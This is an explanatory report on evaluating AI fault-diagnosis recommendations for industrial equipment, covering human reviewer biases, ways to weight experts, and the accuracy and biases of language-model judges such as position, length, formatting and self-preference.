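People who see a number or an answer before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They estimated 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65, although the wheel was obviously irrelevant. A model's diagnosis is even harder to ignore because it is relevant to the engineer's judgement.

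The clearest engineering evidence comes from *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025). Twenty people ran a simulated chemical plant in which one fault set off many alarms at once, and an AI tool gave them a correct or incorrect diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, participants took longer and reported less trust in the tool, but 85% still followed it. Asking engineers whether they trust a model therefore doesn't show whether they would reject its mistakes. With only 20 people, the true share could be from about 62% to 97%, and a reviewer at a desk has more time to think than an operator facing a stream of alarms.

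An earlier experiment in the same thesis found that, overall, a diagnostic tool helped chemical engineering students keep track of the plant. But after the harder of two faults, the students answered 73% of the questions about the plant's state correctly with the tool and 88% without it. The thesis later describes this result as an improvement, so either the two figures are swapped or the tool made the students less aware of what the plant was doing after that fault.

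Experiments in medicine are larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Part of the gap may be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to rate. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which people were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

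The effect can be much smaller when people decide first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. The two imaging experiments differ in other ways, but *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they commit to an answer before seeing it. This supports having engineers write down a diagnosis before they read the model's.

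But reviewers may then defend their own diagnosis. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first impression. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy on a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. Participants kept a correct first answer 85% of the time when the advice was wrong, but switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice only 10% of the time. An engineer who has written "contaminated oil" may likewise reject a correct diagnosis of misalignment.

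An evaluator can measure both errors by including some correct and some deliberately wrong recommendations for cases with a confirmed cause. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, counting only cases where they first disagreed with it. If other cases were counted, a reviewer who agreed with the model from the start would appear to have followed its advice.

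Some answers also change for no reason. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked language models to diagnose industrial faults twice, with no new information in between, and then showed them another diagnosis. Comparing the first two answers shows how often a diagnosis changes on its own, and only changes beyond that rate are evidence that the other diagnosis had an effect. The same control would work with engineers.

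The case file can also anchor reviewers before they see any model's advice. In one Volvo case studied by Seegers and colleagues, a driverless truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The person who reported the problem blamed the speed control. A single AI agent that read this theory based all three of its explanations on it and missed the defect. The researchers' main system gave most of its agents only the observations, including that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit. One of those agents found that the extra speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain.

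A company could likewise show human reviewers the observations in the file but hold back the suspected cause until the reviewers have written their own diagnosis. It should not delete the suspected cause, since in another Volvo case the only explanation that both engineers gave full marks came from the agent that had read the reporter's theory.

### Explanations that sound right

A well-written explanation may make a diagnosis seem more credible than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible for language models but found no study that tested it directly. Engineers can sometimes judge whether a diagnosis is correct separately from how well it is written. The Microsoft engineers rated an older model's root causes readable but mostly wrong, but they had resolved those incidents themselves and knew the recorded cause.

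Kim describes a study outside engineering in which Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. In the turbine example, an engineer can easily check that "the other bearings on the same oil supply have stayed cool" by looking at a few temperature readings, but has nothing to look up for "this pattern is characteristic of misalignment", which sounds just as expert.

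A good rating for an explanation is also weak evidence that the answer it supports is correct. Five experts rated explanations that the model Mistral Large gave for 27 DiagnosticIQ questions. In 85% of the paired ratings, both experts were favourable. Across the whole test, the model chose the answer marked correct about 65% of the time. The 27 questions may have been easier than average, so the comparison is rough.

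### Knowing how the case ended

People judge a decision differently once they know its outcome. In an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), 112 anaesthetists reviewed accounts of injured patients. Each account had two versions that described the same care, but the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

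The same thing can happen when reviewers know what the repair was. Suppose that half of all temperature rises like the turbine's come from dirty oil and half from misalignment, and that an oil check takes one hour and an alignment check takes 20. Checking the oil first takes 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 hours on average to find the cause. Checking the alignment first takes 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 20.5 hours. The oil check is the better first step, but for this turbine, starting with it would have meant finding the cause in 21 hours instead of 20. A reviewer who knows that the bearing was misaligned sees only the wasted hour, so reviewers should rate the model's plan before they learn the cause.

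### Rating the text without the plant

A reviewer who has only the text cannot look at the vibration history or ask what the technicians replaced last month. This may not make the reviewer more cautious, because according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check. The paper-machine analyst who overruled the automated grader could do so because he had access to the plant's monitoring system.

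To find out how much missing information affects reviewers' ratings, a company could have them rate 15 recommendations from the text alone, then rate them again with access to the monitoring system and maintenance records. If many ratings change, the text-only ratings of other recommendations are unreliable too. If hardly any change, the company can skip giving reviewers full access.

### Why agreement is not correctness

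Suppose three reviewers judge whether a diagnosis is right, and each gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are correct with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore correct 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is correct 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

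Ranking these panels by agreement would put the worse one first. The independent reviewers are unanimous in only 52% of cases (0.8³ + 0.2³), while the reviewers who share their errors are always unanimous. High agreement can therefore be a sign that the second and third reviewers add no information.

The DiagnosticIQ answers show that the members of a real panel can be far from independent. If each of the nine practitioners had an independent 45% chance of choosing the keyed answer to each question, we would expect all nine to miss about 0.2 of the 40 questions, but they all missed 12. At least six of the nine chose the keyed answer on 19 questions (47.5%), so a two-thirds majority did barely better than the average practitioner. The answers alone can't show whether the practitioners or the answer key were wrong on the other questions.

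### Estimating accuracy from ratings alone

Latent-class methods are meant to estimate reviewers' accuracy without an answer key. They treat the correct verdict on each recommendation as a hidden category and estimate the error rates that best explain the ratings. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed one such method for clinicians who give different answers about the same patient. The calculation can start with the majority verdicts and estimate how often each reviewer disagrees with them. It then revises the verdicts, giving more weight to reviewers with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

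In the simplest case, two reviewers have the same accuracy *a* and make independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If two reviewers agree on 68% of the recommendations, their accuracy could be 0.8, since they would both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time. It could also be 0.2, which gives the same total, so using the method requires assuming that reviewers are right more often than wrong.

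Reviewers have different error rates, and each may accept bad advice more often than they reject good advice. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns, which are two error rates for each reviewer and the share of recommendations that are good. A table of their accept and reject decisions contains only three independent numbers, so many solutions fit it equally well. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that the problem can be solved with two groups of recommendations if the share of good ones differs between them. There are then six unknowns and six independent numbers. Adding a third reviewer also works with a single group, where there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

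All these calculations assume that, for a given true verdict, reviewers err independently. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, but in half the cases they use a shared rule and give the same verdict, and they judge the rest independently. They agree on 84% of the recommendations (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 68%). If we assumed independence throughout, we would infer that each is right 91% of the time. If they shared every verdict, we would infer that both are always right.

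Hui and Walter's approach also assumes that each reviewer has the same error rates in both groups. The turbine company could not safely use its ordinary and severe alerts as the two groups, because engineers probably make more mistakes on severe faults, which they seldom see. Latent-class methods are better at finding a reviewer who is unusually strict or careless than at finding a mistake the whole panel makes. To find a mistake like that, the company needs some cases with a known answer.

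### Testing and weighting the reviewers

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. It then gives more weight to experts who did well. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, researchers tested experts on past changes in food prices and used the results to weight their forecasts of future changes. For turbine engineers, one seed question could be what the bearing's temperature was after the repair (208°F).

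The experts don't just give a single number. For each quantity, they give a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is

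*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)),

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers in interval *i*, *pᵢ* is the expected share, and χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution with three degrees of freedom. A low score means that a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly by chance.

Suppose two engineers answer ten seed questions. One true answer falls below the first engineer's ranges, four fall in each of the two middle intervals, and one falls above, which gives her a calibration score of 0.83. The second engineer is overconfident. Three true answers fall below his ranges, two in each middle interval and three above, which gives him a score of only 0.002. The method multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges, and can give an expert no weight if calibration is too low. The first engineer would therefore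 dominate the combined estimate.

The method has a strong record, though the design of the early tests favoured it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and Goossens compared it with equal weights and with the best expert alone in 45 studies. It beat equal weights in 44 and beat both alternatives in 27. But the researchers scored the results with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) later set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on the others, and performance weighting still beat equal weighting in most studies.

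Another objection is that studies use too few seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that ten are not enough to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions make the problem worse, because an expert who misunderstands one bearing may get five questions about it wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions.

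The company doesn't need the full method for accept-or-reject ratings. It can count how often each reviewer is right on confirmed cases and give a reviewer with accuracy *a* a weight of ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). These weights are the best choice if reviewers' errors are independent and equally common on good and bad advice. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right only 79% of the time. The weights are 2.20 for the best reviewer and 0.41 for each of the others, so the weighted vote always follows the best reviewer and is right 90% of the time.

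The company has only estimates of these accuracies. A reviewer who gets 9 of 10 confirmed cases right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. With so few cases, it is safer to retrain or replace anyone who does very badly and weight the others equally. The seed cases should include some where the obvious diagnosis was wrong, such as the aircraft radar with the burnt antenna connection, because easy cases will not reveal mistakes the reviewers share.

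### What engineers notice that scores miss

Despite these weaknesses, engineers can judge whether an explanation is right, which no automatic score can reliably do. Seegers and colleagues also had a program check whether their system had found the part of the software that the real repair changed. The program alone would have counted 3 of the 12 failures as successes, since the system named a correct file or module. Both engineers rejected all the system's explanations in these cases because they described the wrong mechanism.

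In a fourth failure, the program found no match because the real repair was spread over 17 files. But both engineers gave the system's first explanation a 4 out of 5, meaning that an engineer who followed it would still make the repair in the right place.

Engineers can also recognise when a wrong answer is still useful. The Volvo system produced a timeline of each failure along with its explanations. In 8 of the 12 cases, both engineers judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. These included two cases in which neither engineer accepted any explanation. A score based only on the final diagnosis would have given the system no credit for that help.

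## Using a language model as the judge

Engineers would need around 260 hours to review 60 turbine alerts. A model judge can grade the recommendations for those alerts in minutes, and unlike a word-overlap score, it can recognise that "misaligned coupling" and "shaft misalignment" are nearly the same diagnosis. But the judge can also be wrong about turbines, and how far its grades can be trusted depends mostly on what information it receives and whether anyone has compared its grades with an engineer's.

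### How a model judge works

The evaluator writes a prompt containing the grading instructions, the facts of the case, the recommendation and the required format. The judge returns a grade, usually with a reason, and a program records it. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, IBM's paper on a system called the Condition Insight Agent, includes an example. Its prompt instructs the judge to act as a strict evaluator and use only the supplied facts. The judge then rates every statement from 1 to 3 on factuality, coherence, relevance, repetitiveness and specificity, with a reason for each score.

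Judges differ mainly in what they receive besides the recommendation:

| Type of grading | What the judge also receives | Question about the turbine |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference | The confirmed cause | Would these steps reveal a misaligned bearing? |
| Without a reference | Only the alert | Is this a sound diagnosis of the temperature rise? |
| Claim by claim | Sensor readings and maintenance records | Do the readings show that the other bearings stayed cool? |
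| Comparison | A second recommendation | Which of the two plans is better? |

A judge without a reference answer has to diagnose the turbine on its own, so it will tend to accept mistakes that it would have made too. A correct reference answer removes much of that difficulty. Checking claims against the turbine's records can expose an invented temperature reading, but the records may not show the cause of the fault. Having the judge compare two plans shows which one it rates higher, but both may be bad.

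The same judge can also give different grades to the same text. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that controls randomness. An evaluator can average the grades from several runs, but this does not remove a preference that is present in every run.

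### Preferences for order, length and layout

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and showed each pair in both orders. A judge with no preference for position would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from half by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. The last two gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so checking only for consistency across repeats would not have revealed their position bias.

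In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that the order of the answers had almost no effect on five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the two answers in each pair were identical, so a judge could call a tie. Order probably matters more when the answers differ and the choice is close, as with two plausible plans for the turbine.

Soumik also measured preferences for length and formatting, using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In one set, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another, both answers had the same content, but one had formatting such as headings and bullet points and the other was in plain prose. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

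| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

If there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge preferred the formatted answer in 88% of pairs. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average, so better readability explains little of the effect. A model that writes numbered steps could therefore score higher than one that gives the same advice in a paragraph.

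Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge, including these five). They compared ordinary answers, which differed in content as well as length, while Soumik tried to change only the length. Soumik's test is more relevant to padded advice, though it used only 50 pairs.

To reduce the effect of answer order, evaluators usually run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik combined this with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small and could be due to chance. To reduce the effect of layout, evaluators can convert all the advice to one format, as in a blind review by engineers.

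Judges may also favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), models that judge images as well as text tended to give their own answers higher scores. Those answers may have been better, so the higher scores don't prove bias. Expert ratings of the same texts can separate the two explanations. If a judge gives its own plans an average of 4.2 and a rival's 3.7, while engineers give them 3.9 and 3.8, the bias is (4.2 − 3.7) − (3.9 − 3.8) = 0.4 points. The evaluator should also remove the authors' names, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias a judge in either direction.

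### A judge with the true failure mode

Lukens and colleagues gave their judge the confirmed cause in each case, which is the best possible reference. Their 294 test cases came from the same website as the turbine case and mostly involved rotating machines such as turbines, pumps and compressors. GPT-3.5 wrote two ten-step plans for each case, one from the alert alone and one from the alert and similar past cases.

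GPT-3.5 was also the judge. It received the alert, the true failure mode and the plan, and decided for each step whether a trained professional would discover the failure mode by carrying out that step alone. A plan succeeded if at least one step passed. By this measure, the plans succeeded for 94.0% of the 399 failure modes without past cases and 96.0% with them. The step that revealed the failure mode also came earlier with past cases, at an average position of 2.49 instead of 3.49.

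One of the paper's authors, an expert on the monitoring software, then checked the plans for ten randomly chosen cases. These cases had 12 failure modes with two plans each, for a total of 24 results. The judge passed 23 of them (95.8%) and the expert passed 17 (70.8%). The judge and the expert agreed on which step would reveal the fault in only 6 (25%).

The judge was almost useless for finding bad plans. It rejected one result and the expert rejected seven, so it accepted at least six that the expert rejected. Even if its one rejection was among those seven, Cohen's kappa is only 0.19.

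Grading step by step makes the judge more likely to pass a plan that would not find the fault, because the plan passes if the judge passes any one step. Suppose none of a plan's ten steps would find the fault, and the judge wrongly passes each step 25% of the time. If these errors are independent, the plan has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% chance of passing. With an error rate of 10% per step, the chance is still 65%.

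The apparent benefit of past cases is therefore doubtful. They added only eight failure modes out of 399, while the judge and the expert differed by six in a sample of 24. The finding that the revealing step came earlier is even weaker evidence, because it depends on the judgement on which the judge and the expert agreed least. The median position of that step was 1 for both kinds of plan, so the judge often accepted the first step as revealing. That would be surprising if correct, since the researchers had asked for the least invasive checks first.

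The expert's verdicts are uncertain too. If the 24 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 24 would run from about 51% to 85%, but they cover only 12 different failure modes, so the real uncertainty is greater. Some disagreements about the revealing step may also come from the wording of the question. The judge rejected the vibration analysis in both turbine plans, but many engineers would expect it to reveal misalignment. Whether it would "explicitly discover" the fault depends on how one interprets the phrase.

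GPT-3.5 is out of date, so these percentages do not describe current judges, and nobody appears to have repeated the check with a newer model. But checking 24 results took little work compared with the whole experiment and lowered the estimated success rate by 25 percentage points. Any evaluator who uses a judge can check a sample of its results in the same way.

### Newer judges

General-purpose judges have improved since then. Norman and colleagues tested judges on a set of questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and coding. Agreement with the correct verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.31 for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026. On a set of chatbot answers judged against human preference, the same two models had kappas of 0.45 and 0.49. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on the preference set and 20th on the other, so a good result on one kind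 of task is weak evidence about another.

There is less evidence from industry. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents that work with data about industrial equipment, for example to forecast a chiller's energy use. The judge receives a description of the expected answer. The researchers compared several judges with four experts on 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick agreed more closely, so they made it the main judge. But it was also one of the seven models in the test, and it tied for the highest completion rate in one of the two set-ups. Using a judge that was not being tested would have ruled out self-preference as an explanation for that result.

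In *PHMForge*, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 30 of the test tasks that pairs of experts had also rated. Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the experts' consensus was 0.61. Agreement was highest on whether a task's answer key was correct (0.71) and lowest on whether the task was realistic (0.55), where the judge's ratings were too high. The judge rated test tasks rather than advice, but a judge that overestimates realism might also overestimate whether a repair plan would work in a real plant.

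### What a reference adds

*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie et al., 2025) compared the same judge with and without a reference. Twelve language models answered 500 medical questions and explained their reasoning. For each question, medical experts had written the correct reasoning as a list of steps. With this reference, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the explanation supported each step, and the score was the share of steps supported. Without the reference, the judge estimated how many steps the question required and how many the explanation covered.

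Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, tested judges on recipes for making materials. Two models each wrote ten recipes, and eight materials researchers and four model judges rated all 20. All of them had the published recipe for comparison. The table shows how closely the scores in each study followed the experts' scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

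| Score | Correlation with experts, medical reasoning | Correlation with experts, materials recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a reference | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Judge without a reference | 0.01 to 0.27 | – |
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.30 to 0.06 |

In the medical study, the judge without a reference gave almost every explanation a high score. Its averages for the twelve models ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. An evaluator who relied on this judge would have concluded that all twelve models reasoned well.

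The comparison probably overstates what the reference contributes. The experts and the judge with the reference looked for the same steps, so the high correlations show that the judge can apply a checklist much as an expert does, but not that it would recognise sound reasoning the checklist leaves out. The judge without a reference also had a vaguer task, because it had to make up its own list of steps.

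A reference does not make up for a weak judge. When Zhou and colleagues had ten judges score the same model's explanations, the seven larger judges gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while the three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89 with the same reference.

A higher reasoning score also did not mean more correct answers. MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score but answered 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning and answered 69.2% correctly. In one example, a model named the wrong bacterium as the cause of a patient's pneumonia but still earned two of the three points. A turbine company that scored only the reasoning might choose a model that explains bearings well but names the wrong fault more often than a lower-scoring one.

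The overall scores in the materials study hide a similar problem. When rating whether someone could realistically carry out the procedure in a laboratory, one version of GPT-4o had a correlation of −0.04 with the experts. The eight experts disagreed about feasibility, so a judge had little consensus to match. But the three most confident experts agreed fairly well (an intraclass correlation of 0.70), and the judge's correlation with them was also −0.04. With 20 recipes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

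The highest overall correlation, 0.80, also came from the comparison with these three experts, who were all master's students. It was the highest of eight correlations (four judges, each compared with two groups of experts), so it would probably be lower in a new sample.

The published recipe shows one procedure that works, but a judge needs its own knowledge of chemistry to decide whether a different procedure would also work. Similarly, a judge given the reference answer "misaligned bearing" knows what the plan should find, but not whether a particular check would find it. A reference therefore helps most in judging whether two texts name the same cause, and much less in judging whether a plan would succeed.

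### Support by the record and agreement with a rule

IBM's Condition Insight Agent summarises a machine's condition and recommends maintenance, using work orders, meter readings, alerts and a list of known failure modes. In one experiment, a language model received either these data in raw form or a structured summary of them, called an evidence packet. Fixed programs produce the packet, for example by counting past repairs and detecting unusual trends. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, checked each statement in the model's output. The share of unsupported statements was 21.4% with raw data and 0.3% with the packet. The share of statements that were specific and useful rose from 20% to 66%.

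Part of the drop in unsupported statements may come from how the researchers measured support. They counted a statement as unsupported if the structured data contained no matching evidence. A model with raw work orders could correctly mention a detail that the packet leaves out, and the judge would count it as unsupported. A model that writes from the packet has the same facts as the judge. The measure also counts only statements that score 1 out of 3 for factuality, so it leaves out partly supported statements, which score 2. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its scores were more favourable but showed the same trends.

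Even a rate of zero unsupported statements would mean only that the statements match the record. The statement "the temperature has risen by 30°F" is supported if the turbine's packet shows that rise, but it is false if the sensor has drifted. "The bearing is misaligned" may be true, but it is unsupported until someone measures the alignment. The rate also doesn't count omissions, such as a missing warning about the new liner.

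The researchers also measured how often the model agreed with a rule, a program that applies fixed criteria to information such as delayed work orders and alerts. Both labelled each machine "Normal", "Needs attention" or "Not enough data". The labels matched for 70% of machines when the model had the packet and a simple prompt, and for 91% when the prompt included the criteria. This shows that the model follows the criteria better when it has them, but not that the criteria are right. If the rule labels the turbine "Normal" because nobody has opened a work order, a model that agrees is making the same mistake.

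Replacing the raw data with the packet nearly eliminated unsupported statements but hardly changed agreement with the rule (68% against 70%), so an evaluator who needs both properties has to measure each separately. Neither measurement shows the machine's actual condition. IBM also tried the system on about 1,500 machines, where staff who overruled it did so mainly because of local knowledge or planned changes in operation. The record probably lacked many of these facts, so a judge with only the record could not have caught the errors.

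Checking support is still worthwhile because an invented reading can send a technician to the wrong part, and an engineer can easily verify the judge's verdict by looking up the reading.

### Errors that judge and author share

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 faults and gets 70 right. A judge without a reference answer accepts 63 of the 70 correct diagnoses. If the judge's errors differ from the model's, it might accept only 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so 63 of the 69 diagnoses it accepts (91%) are right. If it makes most of the same errors as the model, it might accept 24 of the wrong ones, and then only 63 of 87 (72%) are right. The second judge is less accurate, but it gives the model a higher score, 87% instead of 69%.

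A language model used as a judge often shares errors with the model that wrote the recommendation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A judge from another developer is therefore a sensible choice, but it will still share some of the writing model's mistakes. A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automatic judge.

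Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add, and the correction used for several tasks by the same technician can estimate that limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges' errors was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of the mistakes on these items, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

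Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which meant the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between pairs of systems, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. They recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which for the turbine company would be its confirmed cases. Expert ratings of a sample can also help correct a judge's average score.

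### How models treat a diagnosis from outside

A reference helps only if the judge uses it, and a wrong reference can do harm. Experiments that Kim published in October 2026 are relevant to both risks. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first from the plant data alone and later with a conventional statistical program's diagnosis as well.

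The models were right 64.7% of the time on their own and 77.4% of the time when given the program's diagnosis. The program alone was right 83.3% of the time, so its users would have done better on average to ignore the language models. Choosing the correct diagnosis whenever at least one of the two was right would have given 92.8%.

Most of the lost accuracy came from the model not using the program's correct answers. In 295 cases, the program was right and the model had been wrong, and the model still gave a wrong answer in 140 of them (47.5%). In 99 cases, the model had been right and the program was wrong, and the model switched to a wrong answer in only 15 of them (15.2%).

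The averages combine models that behaved in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but abandoned 9 of its 12 correct answers when the program was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers but rejected all 15 corrections. If they behaved the same way as judges, Sonnet would copy the errors in a plant's work orders, and Opus might reject a correct recommendation because its own diagnosis differed from the confirmed cause. But Kim's models were diagnosing, not grading, and the prompt called the program's answer a suggestion. A judge may defer more to a reference presented as the truth.

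Changing the instructions mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. When Kim told the models to follow the evidence and not defer automatically to either source, harmful switches fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis, there were no harmful switches but 215 missed corrections. Writing down a diagnosis first may protect human reviewers from bad advice, but showing a judge its own earlier diagnosis could make it ignore a good reference. Kim always put the earlier diagnosis just before the final instruction, so its position may explain part of the effect.

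In another of Kim's tests, on bearing vibration, better evidence made models less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. One version of the prompt gave only general features of the signal. Another added the frequencies at which particular bearing faults produce vibration, and the signal's strength at those frequencies. The added information reduced the rate of abandoned correct diagnoses by about 25 percentage points on average. Giving a smaller group of five models more time to reason had no clear effect on this rate.

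The turbine company can test its judge by replacing the correct reference diagnosis with a wrong one in some confirmed cases. For example, if the real cause was misalignment and the reference is changed to "contaminated oil", the judge should fail a plan that checks only the alignment. A judge that passes the plan is using its own diagnosis instead of the reference. If the company's references come from unverified work orders, the judge should also flag cases where the sensor data contradict the reference, so that an engineer can review them.

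## Testing whether a score follows expert judgement

Before the turbine company lets an automatic score replace most of its 260 hours of review, it needs to know whether the judge's grades rise and fall with an engineer's. Giving the judge a wrong reference tests only whether it uses the reference. The usual way to test agreement with engineers is to have them rate a sample of recommendations, score the same sample automatically, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores.

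### Three correlation coefficients

Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of values come to lying on a straight line. For ratings *x* and scores *y* with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²).

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values. Kendall's correlation is the share of all pairs of recommendations that the engineer and the score put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. All three correlations range from −1 to 1.

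Suppose an engineer rates four recommendations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a score gives them 10, 30, 20 and 100. The score swaps the middle two. Pearson's correlation is 0.82, Spearman's 0.80 and Kendall's 0.67, so correlations from two papers are comparable only if both used the same coefficient. Without the swap, Spearman's and Kendall's would be 1, but Pearson's would be only 0.89, because 100 lies far from the line through the other points.

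Rank correlations penalise a score for putting two items in the wrong order, even when the items are almost equally good. For this reason, an annual competition for translation metrics switched to Pearson's correlation for comparing systems in 2014, according to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020). Rank correlations are also difficult to use with five-point ratings, because most of 100 recommendations will share a rating with many others and have no clear rank.

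### Ranking models and ranking recommendations

The choice of what to correlate usually matters more than the coefficient. In this invented example, three models each write three recommendations, one per alert. Each cell gives the engineers' rating, then a similarity score.

| Model | Alert 1 | Alert 2 | Alert 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 0.5 | 2 / 0.4 | 3 / 0.3 | 2 / 0.4 |
| B | 2 / 0.6 | 3 / 0.5 | 4 / 0.4 | 3 / 0.5 |
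| C | 3 / 0.7 | 4 / 0.6 | 5 / 0.5 | 4 / 0.6 |

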